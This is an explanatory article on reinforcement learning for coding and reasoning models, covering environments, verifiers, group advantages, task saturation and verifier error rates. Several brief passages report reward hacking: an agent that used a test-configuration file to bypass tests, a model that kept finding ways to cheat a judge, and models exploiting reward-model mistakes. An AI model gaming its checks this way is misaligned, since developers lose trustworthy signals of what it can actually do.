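# Reinforcement learning environments and verifiers as a limit on extending reasoning and coding models

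## What does reinforcement learning need besides a model and GPUs?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Once a large language model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to make it better at mathematics, programming and using software tools. Generating the attempts and computing the changes to the weights both require many graphics processors (GPUs).

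DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an influential paper on the method, concludes that the key to better reasoning is "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources". A model that writes and runs code also needs an isolated computer for every attempt. An outside actor, meaning anyone who further trains a model they didn't build, might have excellent weights and plenty of rented GPUs but still lack the questions, the verifier and the isolated computers.

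### One coding task, from bug report to weight update

In an invented example, an open-source calendar library rejects the date 29 February 2000 because its author forgot that century years are leap years when they are divisible by 400. A maintainer later fixes the bug and adds a test for it. To turn this into training material, a developer restores the repository to the commit (the saved version) just before the fix. The bug report becomes the prompt. The maintainer's test, which fails on the old code, becomes part of the verifier, and the fix serves as a reference solution.

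All of this goes into a container image, a frozen file system with the right compilers and libraries installed. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the training of a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model, describes images with just these contents. Reflection had AI agents build many of them from past changes to software repositories, then ran each verifier twice to check that it rejected the code before the reference repair and accepted it afterwards. Reflection also discarded tasks in which the repair broke tests that had passed before.

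*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon runs the next stage. For each attempt, the system starts a sandbox from the task's image. The model only produces text, so software called a harness picks out the commands in that text (open this file, change this line, run these tests), carries them out in the sandbox and returns the results. The model reads them and writes its next command, and the cycle repeats. In Reflection's training run, the median attempt took about 12 minutes, and roughly 2% took more than an hour.

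When the model stops, Amazon's trainer extracts a patch, the list of changes the model made to the files. It applies the patch in a second sandbox, started from the same image, and runs the tests there, so nothing else the model did in the first sandbox can affect the result. The trainer also removes test-configuration files from the patch, because an earlier agent used one to bypass the tests.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the calendar bug. The first adds the missing exception, and every test passes. The second deletes the date check, so the library accepts 30 February and an older test fails. The third edits the wrong file, and the fourth reaches its text limit before fixing anything. The verifier scores the first attempt 1 and the others 0. The trainer compares the four scores, updates the weights and deletes the sandboxes. Amazon and Reflection overlap these stages, updating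 the weights while slower attempts are still running.

An *environment* consists of the files, tools, and simulated applications a model can act on, and the rules for how its actions change them. A *task* is a prompt that sets a goal inside an environment, together with a *verifier* that checks whether the model met it. The verifier can be a test suite, a program that compares the final answer with the correct one, or a second model that applies a rubric. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, and a *group* is a set of rollouts on the same task that the trainer compares.

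People use the word "environment" to mean different things. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI, found that some use it for a single container with one task, and others for a collection of containers with many tasks. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an interview with the startup Prime Intellect, uses it for the task, harness and grading rubric together. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, object that researchers say "environment scaling" whether they are collecting more rollouts, writing more tasks or building settings with new rules.

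Counting tasks is safer than counting environments, because a replica of a spreadsheet program can host hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment commonly holds one. "A thousand environments" might therefore mean a thousand bugs to fix or several hundred thousand office tasks.

### How scores become a weight update

A score of 1 says little by itself, since a model that always solves a task has nothing to learn from solving it again. The trainer therefore asks how much better a rollout did than the others in its group. In the simplest version, a rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G:

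$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

In the calendar example the mean is 0.25. The successful rollout gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Other outcomes for a group of four give other values:

| Rewards | Mean | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
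| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | none |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | none | 0 |

The last two rows matter most for the supply of tasks. A group in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails uses as much GPU time as any other but contributes nothing to the update. As a model masters its tasks, more groups contain only successes, which is one cause of saturation.

The trainer next raises the probability of the text in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage. So if the successful rollout spent ten minutes reading irrelevant files before it found the leap-year rule, the update rewards the reading as much as the repair. Such accidents average out only over many rollouts.

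A good environment can provide finer feedback on individual actions. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a method that restores a sandbox to a point in the middle of a rollout, tries a different action and has the verifier score the result. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of repairing real software bugs, the method scored 5.0 percentage points higher than ordinary training given the same amount of time.

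DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58 in the calendar example. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that, as a side effect, tasks the model almost always or almost never solves get larger advantages than tasks it solves half the time. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division and so returns to the simple formula. Another variant compares each rollout with the mean of the *other* rollouts, which here gives +1 and −⅓. A derivation in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that these are the simple advantages multiplied by a constant, G/(G−1). The choice of variant affects how well training goes, but all of them need a task on which the model's rollouts differ and a verifier that can detect the difference.

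Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of rollouts. For its first reasoning model, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Reflection generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs.

### Imitation, preferences and verifiable rewards

The older way to teach a model a skill is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Wang and colleagues show that SFT and reinforcement learning share one formula and differ only in the weight given to each token. That weight is always 1 in SFT, while in reinforcement learning it is the token's advantage, which can be negative, so the model also learns from its own failures.

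SFT needs a person or another model to produce good solutions, while reinforcement learning can work from a way to recognise them, which makes it especially attractive when no one has good examples to copy. But reinforcement learning needs several rollouts with different outcomes and a verifier that scores them correctly, whereas one good example is enough for SFT. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer SFT because large reinforcement learning pipelines are hard to build. Many outside actors are in that position, but an environment is still useful to them because its successful rollouts can serve as examples for SFT.

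In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the first popular chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. That prediction determines the main model's reward. The main model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so DeepSeek avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check of whether the answer matches the correct one or the code passes its tests.

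The drawback is that RLVR works only where somebody can write such a check. The two methods have since become less distinct. For software tasks, Reflection used a judge model in addition to tests. The judge inspected rollouts that had passed and cancelled the reward where it found cheating.

The method spread quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which averaged 74% on a US mathematics competition, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning, and that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on the first stage of training. Two months later *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave RLVR its name and published a full recipe. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with a model that improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same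 competition without any worked examples to imitate. DeepSeek had not yet applied the method widely to software engineering, because evaluating each attempt took too long. By May 2025 OpenAI (2025) had trained codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent, on real programming tasks in various environments. This kind of training is now routine at large companies. Amazon's sandbox service, for example, supported 122 coding-agent training runs in two weeks of 2026.

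### Outside actors and what they hold

The most common outside actor is an organisation that builds on weights someone else has published. Lambert and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, started from Meta's Llama 3.1. Amazon's runs trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. A rival lab that obtains a competitor's weights already has tasks, sandboxes and staff from work on its own models. Holders of stolen weights could be anyone from a criminal group to a government or a rival lab, and what they lack depends heavily on which of these they are.

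All of them have a file of numbers, usually with a short description of the network's structure and the table that converts text into tokens. The file contains no tasks, verifiers, sandboxes or harness. The Tülu 3 release provides the weights, the reinforcement learning datasets and the training code as separate downloads, and a developer who publishes only the weights withholds the other two. The file also lacks the working knowledge a developer gains during training. Reflection, for example, kept revising its judge's instructions as the model found new ways to cheat, and removed tasks that turned out to be faulty.

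The weights do carry skills from earlier training, though, and some of those skills can help make the missing pieces. Reflection used AI agents to build its environments and AI judges to vet them. Someone with a strong coding model can therefore use it to produce tasks and tests, which narrows the gap.

### What "bottleneck" means

Barber and Denain write that creating tasks and environments has "become a key bottleneck for scaling capabilities". They also report that AI companies spend far more on compute than on environments. Both can be true if a bottleneck is the input that would improve the model most if it alone were increased, which may not be the input companies spend the most on.

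An outside actor with a thousand GPUs and five hundred tasks, all of which its model already solves, would be limited by its tasks, even though nearly all its money would go on GPUs. Doubling the GPUs would produce twice as many groups with zero advantage, while five hundred harder tasks would let the model start learning again. An actor with a million good tasks and eight GPUs would be limited by compute instead. The bottleneck therefore depends on the actor and changes over time, and relieving one usually exposes another.

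Tasks, verifiers and sandboxes may limit outside actors who have good weights more than GPU hours do. Many people in the field believe something like this. Zhang and colleagues, for example, argue that the bottleneck has moved from model capacity to the supply of experience, but theirs is a position paper and does not measure the shift.

Reflection increased compute and tasks together, so it is unclear from its results which of them raised its model's scores. The scores kept rising as the company added compute, with no sign of a plateau. But Reflection had also collected several million tasks and filtered them down to nearly one million of the hardest and best, a supply that few outside actors could match. It changed the mixture of tasks five times during the run and added a harder set of software tasks 83% of the way through.

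## Why does training stall when suitable tasks run out?

A group of rollouts trains the model only if some pass and others fail. How often this happens depends on the size of the group and on the model's pass rate, which is how often the verifier accepts its rollouts on a task. Training changes the pass rate, so a task can stop being useful partway through a run.

### How often a group has mixed results

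Suppose the model passes a task with probability p and makes G independent attempts. All G succeed with probability p^G, and all G fail with probability (1−p)^G. Both can't happen at once, so the chance of at least one success and at least one failure is:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With 64 rollouts and a pass rate of 0.1%, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999^64, or about 94%, so only 6% of groups give the trainer anything to compare. At a pass rate of 50%, practically every group is mixed. At 99%, the model succeeds 64 times in a row about 53% of the time, and 47% of groups are mixed. The formula gives the same answer for p and 1−p:

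| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% | 40% |
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% | 99% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% | about 100% |
| 50% | 99% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |

A mixed group can still provide very little training signal. With the simple advantages (reward minus group mean), the absolute advantages in a group of G rollouts sum to 2(G−1)p(1−p) on average, where p is the pass rate. For 64 rollouts, the sum is 31.5 at a pass rate of 50% and about 1.2 at 99%. A task the model almost always solves therefore provides about 4% of the signal of a task it solves half the time, but uses as many rollouts.

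An impossible task may become just hard as the model improves. But a task that has become too easy usually stays too easy, as Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They therefore removed any task permanently once its pass rate reached 90%, and the model's final performance improved. They also left groups with identical rewards out of each update.

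Dynamic sampling, a filter that uses more compute, keeps generating new groups until the batch contains enough mixed ones. If one group in four is mixed, it has to generate an average of four groups of rollouts for each useful one.

Developers can also filter tasks before training starts. In *Golden Goose*, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) discarded questions from some of their training data if the model answered them correctly in all 16 attempts. This kind of filter takes little compute but is crude. A developer who also discarded every task with no success in 16 attempts would lose 85% of the tasks with a true pass rate of 1%, even though nearly half the groups of 64 rollouts on those tasks would contain both successes and failures.

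These filters save GPU time or improve the updates, but they don't add tasks, and the stricter ones make the supply run out sooner.

### How fast a run uses up its tasks

A software-engineering run with 16 tasks per step and 64 rollouts per task would need 16,000 tasks to go 1,000 steps without repeats, and would produce about a million rollouts. If only a quarter of the candidate tasks suit the model, the developer has to start with 64,000.

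Mathematics runs often use many more tasks per step because attempts don't need a sandbox. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 512 prompts per step, which would use up 16,000 tasks in 31 steps. They had 48,000 problems, so their 200-step run went through the set about twice.

Some companies can avoid repeating training tasks, but academic groups usually can't. Cursor, a coding company, never trained its model on the same prompt twice, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Khatri and colleagues had about 52,000 training problems. At their standard 48 problems per step, these last about 1,080 steps, while their longest run took 7,400.

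Repeating problems does no harm in itself as long as the results still vary, but they quickly stop varying. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tracked this in *Composition-RL* while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,000 competition mathematics problems. The share of problems the model solved on every attempt rose from near zero to more than 50% within 50 steps, then settled at about 75%. The model failed every time on only about 5%. This left roughly 3,000 useful problems, and nearly all the rest were too easy.

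### The ceiling on a fixed set of tasks

Khatri and colleagues asked what happens to performance when a developer keeps adding compute to such a run. In experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics, they found that an S-shaped curve describes progress well:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and R_C is the pass rate after compute C, both averaged over 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B sets the slope, and a larger B means the pass rate rises faster.

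If B = 2, close to the value fitted for their best recipe, the model has half of its total gain at the midpoint. Twice that compute gives 80% of the gain, four times gives 94%, and eight times gives 98%. The last doubling uses as much compute as all the training before it and adds about 4% of the gain.

The curve predicted well. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely matched its results at 100,000.

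The equation holds for a fixed model and fixed training data. The experiments didn't vary the number of problems, so they don't show that a shortage of tasks caused the ceiling. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, and larger batches, longer answers and a bigger model raised it too. An outside actor whose model has stopped improving might therefore need a better training recipe before it needs more tasks.

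Cheng and colleagues later tested the S-curve against a simpler law, in which performance rises by the same amount each time compute doubles and never levels off. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the run on mathematics alone followed the simpler law more closely, while the run on mathematics and code flattened as the S-curve predicts. Predictions were reliable for mathematics benchmarks but much less reliable for coding and planning.

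The same researchers add that the plateau usually arrives late, far beyond what most developers with limited compute can reach. Many small outside developers will run out of money while training is still improving their models, so the plateau won't be what limits them.

### New tasks for models that have stopped improving

A more direct test is to give new tasks to a model that has stopped improving. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) did this with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its developers had trained it for more than 20,000 hours on H100 GPUs, using about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, logic, science and following instructions, and its performance had levelled off.

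The new tasks came from 400 hand-built environments. Each has a question template, a program that generates problems at a chosen difficulty, and a verifier. The sorting environment generates a random list of numbers, with longer lists at higher difficulty, asks the model to sort it without running any code, and compares the answer with the output of an ordinary sorting program. Other environments use problems that are easier to check than to solve. The Sudoku generator blanks out cells in a completed grid, and the verifier only has to check that the solution follows the rules.

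The difficulty adapts to the model. Every environment starts at level 0. Once the model has made enough attempts at the highest level in use and got at least 90% of them right, the software adds the next level. It also drops the lowest levels when the range grows too wide, so most problems are near the limit of the model's ability. Each environment keeps its own range because level 5 in sorting isn't comparable to level 5 in Sudoku.

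Training on these environments raised the model's average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 H100-hours. Continuing on the old problems raised it by 0.49 points in 3,600 hours. At this stage, the model therefore improved more than 20 times as much per GPU-hour on the new environments as on the old problems.

However, the comparison changes several things at once: the tasks are new, they cover different subjects, and their difficulty adapts. To isolate the effect of adaptive difficulty, Zeng and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting and multiplication, with difficulty either fixed or adaptive. When the fixed range covered only easy problems, the share of mixed groups fell to zero and learning stopped. Learning continued with a fixed range that extended to very hard problems, but it was slow because few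 problems suited the model at any given time.

The three-point gain was on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Reflection's coding model has more than 300 times as many. The gain shows that the smaller model had room to improve, so its size wasn't what had stopped it. But it is weak evidence of how many points new tasks would add to a frontier model, which may already have mastered everything these puzzles teach. The puzzles also involve no tools, files or long sequences of actions, and tasks that do are the most expensive to build.

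Lu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, found that only about 25% of the same saturated model's 136,000 training problems still produced both successes and failures. To replace the rest, they took text that had been unusable for RLVR because no program can check it, such as mathematical proofs from a web forum and worked answers from science textbooks. GPT-5 removed an important passage from each text and wrote plausible but wrong alternatives. The model being trained has to pick the missing passage from among these alternatives, and the verifier only has to compare its choice with the correct option. The method yielded more than 700,000 tasks.

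About 70% of these questions gave the saturated model mixed results, but that figure overstates their usefulness. A model guessing at random among nine options would get mixed results in 85% of its groups of 16 attempts. Scores on separate benchmarks are better evidence. After about 1,100 more H100-hours of training on them, the model had gained 3.48 points on science questions, compared with 0.13 from continuing on the old data.

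A stronger model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, levelled off or got worse after only about 300 steps on the old problems, whereas the 1.5-billion-parameter model's predecessor had kept improving for more than 2,000. When training continued, the Qwen model gained 2.27 points with the new tasks added and lost 0.79 without them. A better model starts with a higher pass rate, so it has less left to learn from a given set of tasks. If the pattern continues at larger sizes, public tasks will run out fastest for whoever obtains the best weights.

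Xu and colleagues, by contrast, made easy problems hard again by chaining them together, without looking for new material. Two invented examples are "How many primes are there below 20?" (8) and "What is 5% of 240?" (12). The combined problem defines X as the number of primes below 20, sets Y to X − 3, and asks for Y% of 240. The answer is still 12, so the old verifier works, but the model must now solve both parts. Twelve thousand problems allow about 144 million ordered pairs.

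Compared with training on the original problems, training on chained problems raised the average score across six benchmarks by 3.3 points for a 4-billion-parameter model, 3.7 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 4.3 for a 14-billion-parameter model. A subset of the chained problems no larger than the original set of 12,000 produced most of that gain, so difficulty seems to have mattered more than quantity. The 30-billion-parameter model gained 10.5 points, but its comparison run scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter model's, which suggests that run went badly.

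Chaining suits problems with numerical answers. Two software bugs in unrelated repositories don't combine so neatly.

### Training on very few tasks

Several experiments suggest that a developer does not need a constant supply of tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), which describes the most extreme of them, concludes that training on one problem can match training on thousands. The model kept improving on other problems after it had mastered the training problem.

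This is consistent with the arithmetic of mixed groups, because a model that has "mastered" a problem may still fail it 1% of the time, and then 47% of groups of 64 are mixed. A single problem may also reward general habits, such as checking one's work, that help on other problems. The paper's explanation is that the base model, which had only learned to predict text, already had the reasoning ability, and a small amount of training was enough to bring it out.

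Reusing problems may also reduce the number of tasks needed. *Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Tan and colleagues trained Qwen models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics. Models trained on up to about 25 passes through the same data performed nearly as well as those trained on an equal amount of fresh data. If that held for software tasks, the 1,000-step run above would need 640 tasks instead of 16,000, but the study covered only mathematics, so the same reduction can't be assumed.

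Bauer and colleagues used between 100 and 500 tasks to train a 4-billion-parameter model on three kinds of puzzle. Each run took 5 to 12 hours on four GPUs. Training on 100 tasks of mixed difficulty raised accuracy on spatial puzzles from 26.1% to 56.6%. On counting problems, training on either 100 mixed tasks or 500 easy ones raised accuracy from 31.3% to 44.2%, but training on 100 easy ones lowered it to 21.9%.

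Larger task sets sometimes did worse, but the number of training steps was fixed, so the model trained on each task in a larger set fewer times. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so small differences are unreliable. The test puzzles also came from the same generators as the training puzzles. The experiment shows that a small actor can cheaply teach a model a narrow skill, which is much easier than making it better at programming in general.

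Another way to get more training from a fixed set of tasks is to make more attempts at each one, as Hu and colleagues' BroRL method does. This could help because, as the table above shows, going from 64 to 512 rollouts at a pass rate of 0.1% raises the chance of a mixed group from 6% to 40%.

A success this rare takes about 1,000 attempts on average, however the trainer groups them. At 12 minutes per attempt, the median for Reflection's coding rollouts, one success takes about 200 hours of sandbox time. GPUs and sandboxes can therefore partly replace well-chosen tasks, but it takes a lot of them. Larger groups also don't help with a task the model can never solve. For more ordinary tasks, group size hardly matters. Khatri and colleagues varied it from 8 to 32 while keeping the total number of rollouts fixed, and the curves barely changed.

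### Drawing out ability and adding ability

The experiments with few tasks and those with saturated models are easier to reconcile if we distinguish training that *draws out* an existing ability from training that *adds* a new one. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises that 1% to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but training has drawn out an ability it already had. If the model fails a problem in thousands of attempts before training and solves it afterwards, training has arguably added an ability.

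Researchers try to distinguish drawing out existing ability from adding new ability by measuring pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. Drawing out ability raises pass@1, while adding ability should also raise pass@N when N is large.

Reinforcement learning can either reduce or increase the number of problems a model solves when given many attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics usually raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1,024, so the model became more reliable but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts. In its solutions to 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. On BoxNet, a planning task at which the original model nearly always failed, both measures rose: pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9%, and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Cursor likewise reports that its coding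 model's average score and its best score over several attempts rose together.

Even a rise in pass@N doesn't prove that the model learned something new. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that pass@N can rise when training only makes a rare but valid strategy more common. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, but a strategy that the original model uses 1% of the time would usually not appear in 16 attempts.

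Whether training stalls seems to depend largely on how difficult the tasks are. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, divided a set of mathematics problems by difficulty and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each part. Training on the easy problems lowered pass@128 on all three benchmarks, by 1.8 to 4.7 points. Training on the hard problems raised it slightly on two benchmarks and lowered it slightly on the third.

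When training on hard problems continued for four times as long, the model solved more and more of the problems that the original model could not. It also lost the ability to solve some easy ones, and its overall pass@128 fell. So a developer who wants a model to gain new abilities needs hard tasks, and probably some easy ones to prevent this loss.

How much an outside actor can improve a model depends largely on how much reinforcement learning the previous owner did. A model that has had little may improve a great deal with a few hundred tasks, or perhaps even one. A leading lab's model has probably already been through millions of rollouts, which used up the easy gains. Improving it further in the same subjects takes harder tasks, because it can already solve most public ones easily.

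New tasks can still improve a model in a neglected subject. Lu and colleagues used web pages to make 180,000 questions on cybersecurity, which had no open RLVR data. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on these questions for 100 steps raised its average on three cybersecurity benchmarks by 4.44 points.

### Why variety matters as well as number

To get better at unfamiliar problems, a model needs practice on different kinds of tasks. One sorting environment can generate any number of problems, but they all train the same skill. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, keeping everything else the same, then tested them on 50 environments that none of them had trained on. For every model, accuracy rose with the number of training environments.

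Developers can sometimes add variety by combining existing environments instead of building new ones from scratch. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, automatically joined environments wherever the output of one could serve as the input of the next. They sometimes asked the model for every intermediate result, and sometimes shuffled the operations and asked it to work out the order. Training on combinations of 50 environments did about as well as training on 300 separate ones. With all 300 environments and the same number of training problems, training on combinations raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average score from 48.2 to 51.3, while training on the environments separately raised it to 48.8.

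Varied tasks in one subject help a model less in others. In a comparison by Lu and colleagues, Zeng's environments helped the saturated model a lot in mathematics but less in science and coding. Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to their 48,000 in mathematics, and the model improved at coding but not in every other area. Developers who want a better programming agent will therefore get limited help from the largest and cheapest collections, which consist of mathematics problems and puzzles. They need tasks from many repositories, languages and kinds of work, each with a verifier that scores results correctly.

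## How accurate does a verifier have to be?

A verifier can accept a failed attempt (a *false positive*) or reject a successful one (a *false negative*). Training can still work with many errors of either kind if they occur at random. False positives that the model can learn to produce are much more harmful, and can ruin a run even if they are rare at the start. No single accuracy figure therefore separates good verifiers from bad ones, but hard tasks need better verifiers than easy ones, as some simple arithmetic shows.

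### The arithmetic of rare successes

Suppose a model really solves a task in 2% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts every success but also 5% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed and 980 fail. The verifier rewards the 20 successes and 49 of the failures, so only 20 of the 69 rewarded attempts, or 29%, are real successes. If p is the true success rate, t the share of successes that the verifier accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts, then:

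$$\text{real share of rewarded attempts} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

The same verifier works well on a task that the model solves half the time. The last column of this table gives the highest false-positive rate at which nine out of ten rewards would still be real:

| True success rate | Real share of rewards if f = 5% | Highest f for 90% real rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 11% |
| 10% | 69% | 1.2% |
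| 2% | 29% | 0.23% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.011% |

How much the false rewards matter depends on how the developer uses the accepted rollouts. If they become examples for supervised fine-tuning, 71% of what the model imitates is wrong. Reinforcement learning tolerates false rewards better because it also learns from the attempts that the verifier rejects. The average reward in the example is 0.069, so the average advantage is about +0.93 for a real success and about −0.02 for a failure. Rewarded failures push the model the wrong way, but the penalties on the 95% of failures that the verifier catches outweigh them.

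In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) developed this into a theory of training with random verifier errors. Whether the model improves depends on J = t − f, the rate at which the verifier accepts successes minus the rate at which it accepts failures. The model improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. In the example, J is 0.95, so errors slow learning slightly but don't reverse it. According to the theory, a model trained with a noisy verifier eventually reaches the same accuracy as one trained with a perfect verifier, as long as J is positive.

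Averaging out false rewards can be expensive on hard tasks because the developer has to pay for enough rollouts to do it. With 16 rollouts per group, 68% of the groups in the example contain at least one reward, but only 28% contain a real success. About 60% of the groups with a reward therefore contain only false rewards.

False positives also make it harder for developers to filter out impossible tasks. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees want to see at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts before they use a task. With a 5% false-positive rate, an impossible task has a 96% chance of passing the 64-rollout check.

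False negatives do the same damage on very easy tasks. If a model solves a task 98% of the time and the verifier rejects 5% of its correct solutions, the verifier will mark about 69 of every 1,000 attempts as failures, and 49 of those will be correct. But developers usually drop tasks this easy, while they need the hard tasks on which false positives do the most harm.

### Mathematics: right answers in the wrong form

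A rule-based mathematics checker applies some rules of equivalence, such as 1/2 = 0.5, but no set of rules covers every way to write an answer. These checkers therefore often reject right answers, though they rarely accept wrong ones.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested the three most popular checkers on 8,000 answers to problems from four public training sets. GPT-4o judged which answers were correct, and it agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 1,000. When the checkers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. On general science questions, they accepted less than 60% of the correct answers. The checkers also did worse on answers from stronger models, because those models solve problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

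*TinyV* (2025) identifies words in the answer, as opposed to pure notation, as the main cause of false negatives, and gives this as a reason why developers often leave hard-to-check problems out of their training sets. The checker's settings also matter a great deal. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same correct rewrites. An outside actor who knows to check the settings can fix this for free.

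The usual remedy is a second check. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open model from Prime Intellect, reports that a rule-based checker used on 21,200 mathematics problems rejected a "non-negligible fraction" of correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter judge model therefore rechecked every answer that the checker had marked wrong. Accepted answers didn't need rechecking, because they were almost certainly right.

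Huang and colleagues tested the same design with a smaller judge. The design raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and added about 26% to the training time. Training longer with the rule-based checker alone did not reach the same score.

A second check of this kind can only add acceptances, so it suits problems that the model often solves. Suppose the model solves a problem in 2% of attempts and the first checker accepts 86% of correct answers. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge used as the second check would receive about 3 correct answers that the checker missed, along with 980 wrong ones. If it accepted 1% of the wrong answers, it would add about 10 false rewards while recovering about 3 correct answers.

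### Coding: tests that demand too much or too little

Test suites reject some correct solutions and accept some incorrect ones. Tests written for a particular fix may require details that were not in the bug report, and they may also miss whole classes of error.

The best evidence comes from benchmarks, which developers build much like training tasks but usually check more carefully. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bugs from open-source Python projects, and three software engineers reviewed each task before its release in 2024. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

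OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit behind that decision. The company took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced a particular implementation. One test imported a function by a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't specify. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

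The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI selected because a strong model struggled on them, and broken tests would be concentrated there. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark, but OpenAI didn't check the tasks outside the group it selected. That group may still be the relevant one for training, because a developer who filters out everything the model already solves ends up with a similar selection. In such a selection, a task may look hard because it is broken.

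OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because every model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory, and so must have seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning mentioned a detail from the project's later release notes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. They differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers picked as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in only 4.1%. This is a problem for anyone hoping to vet tasks with AI alone,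 because such tests produce false positives.

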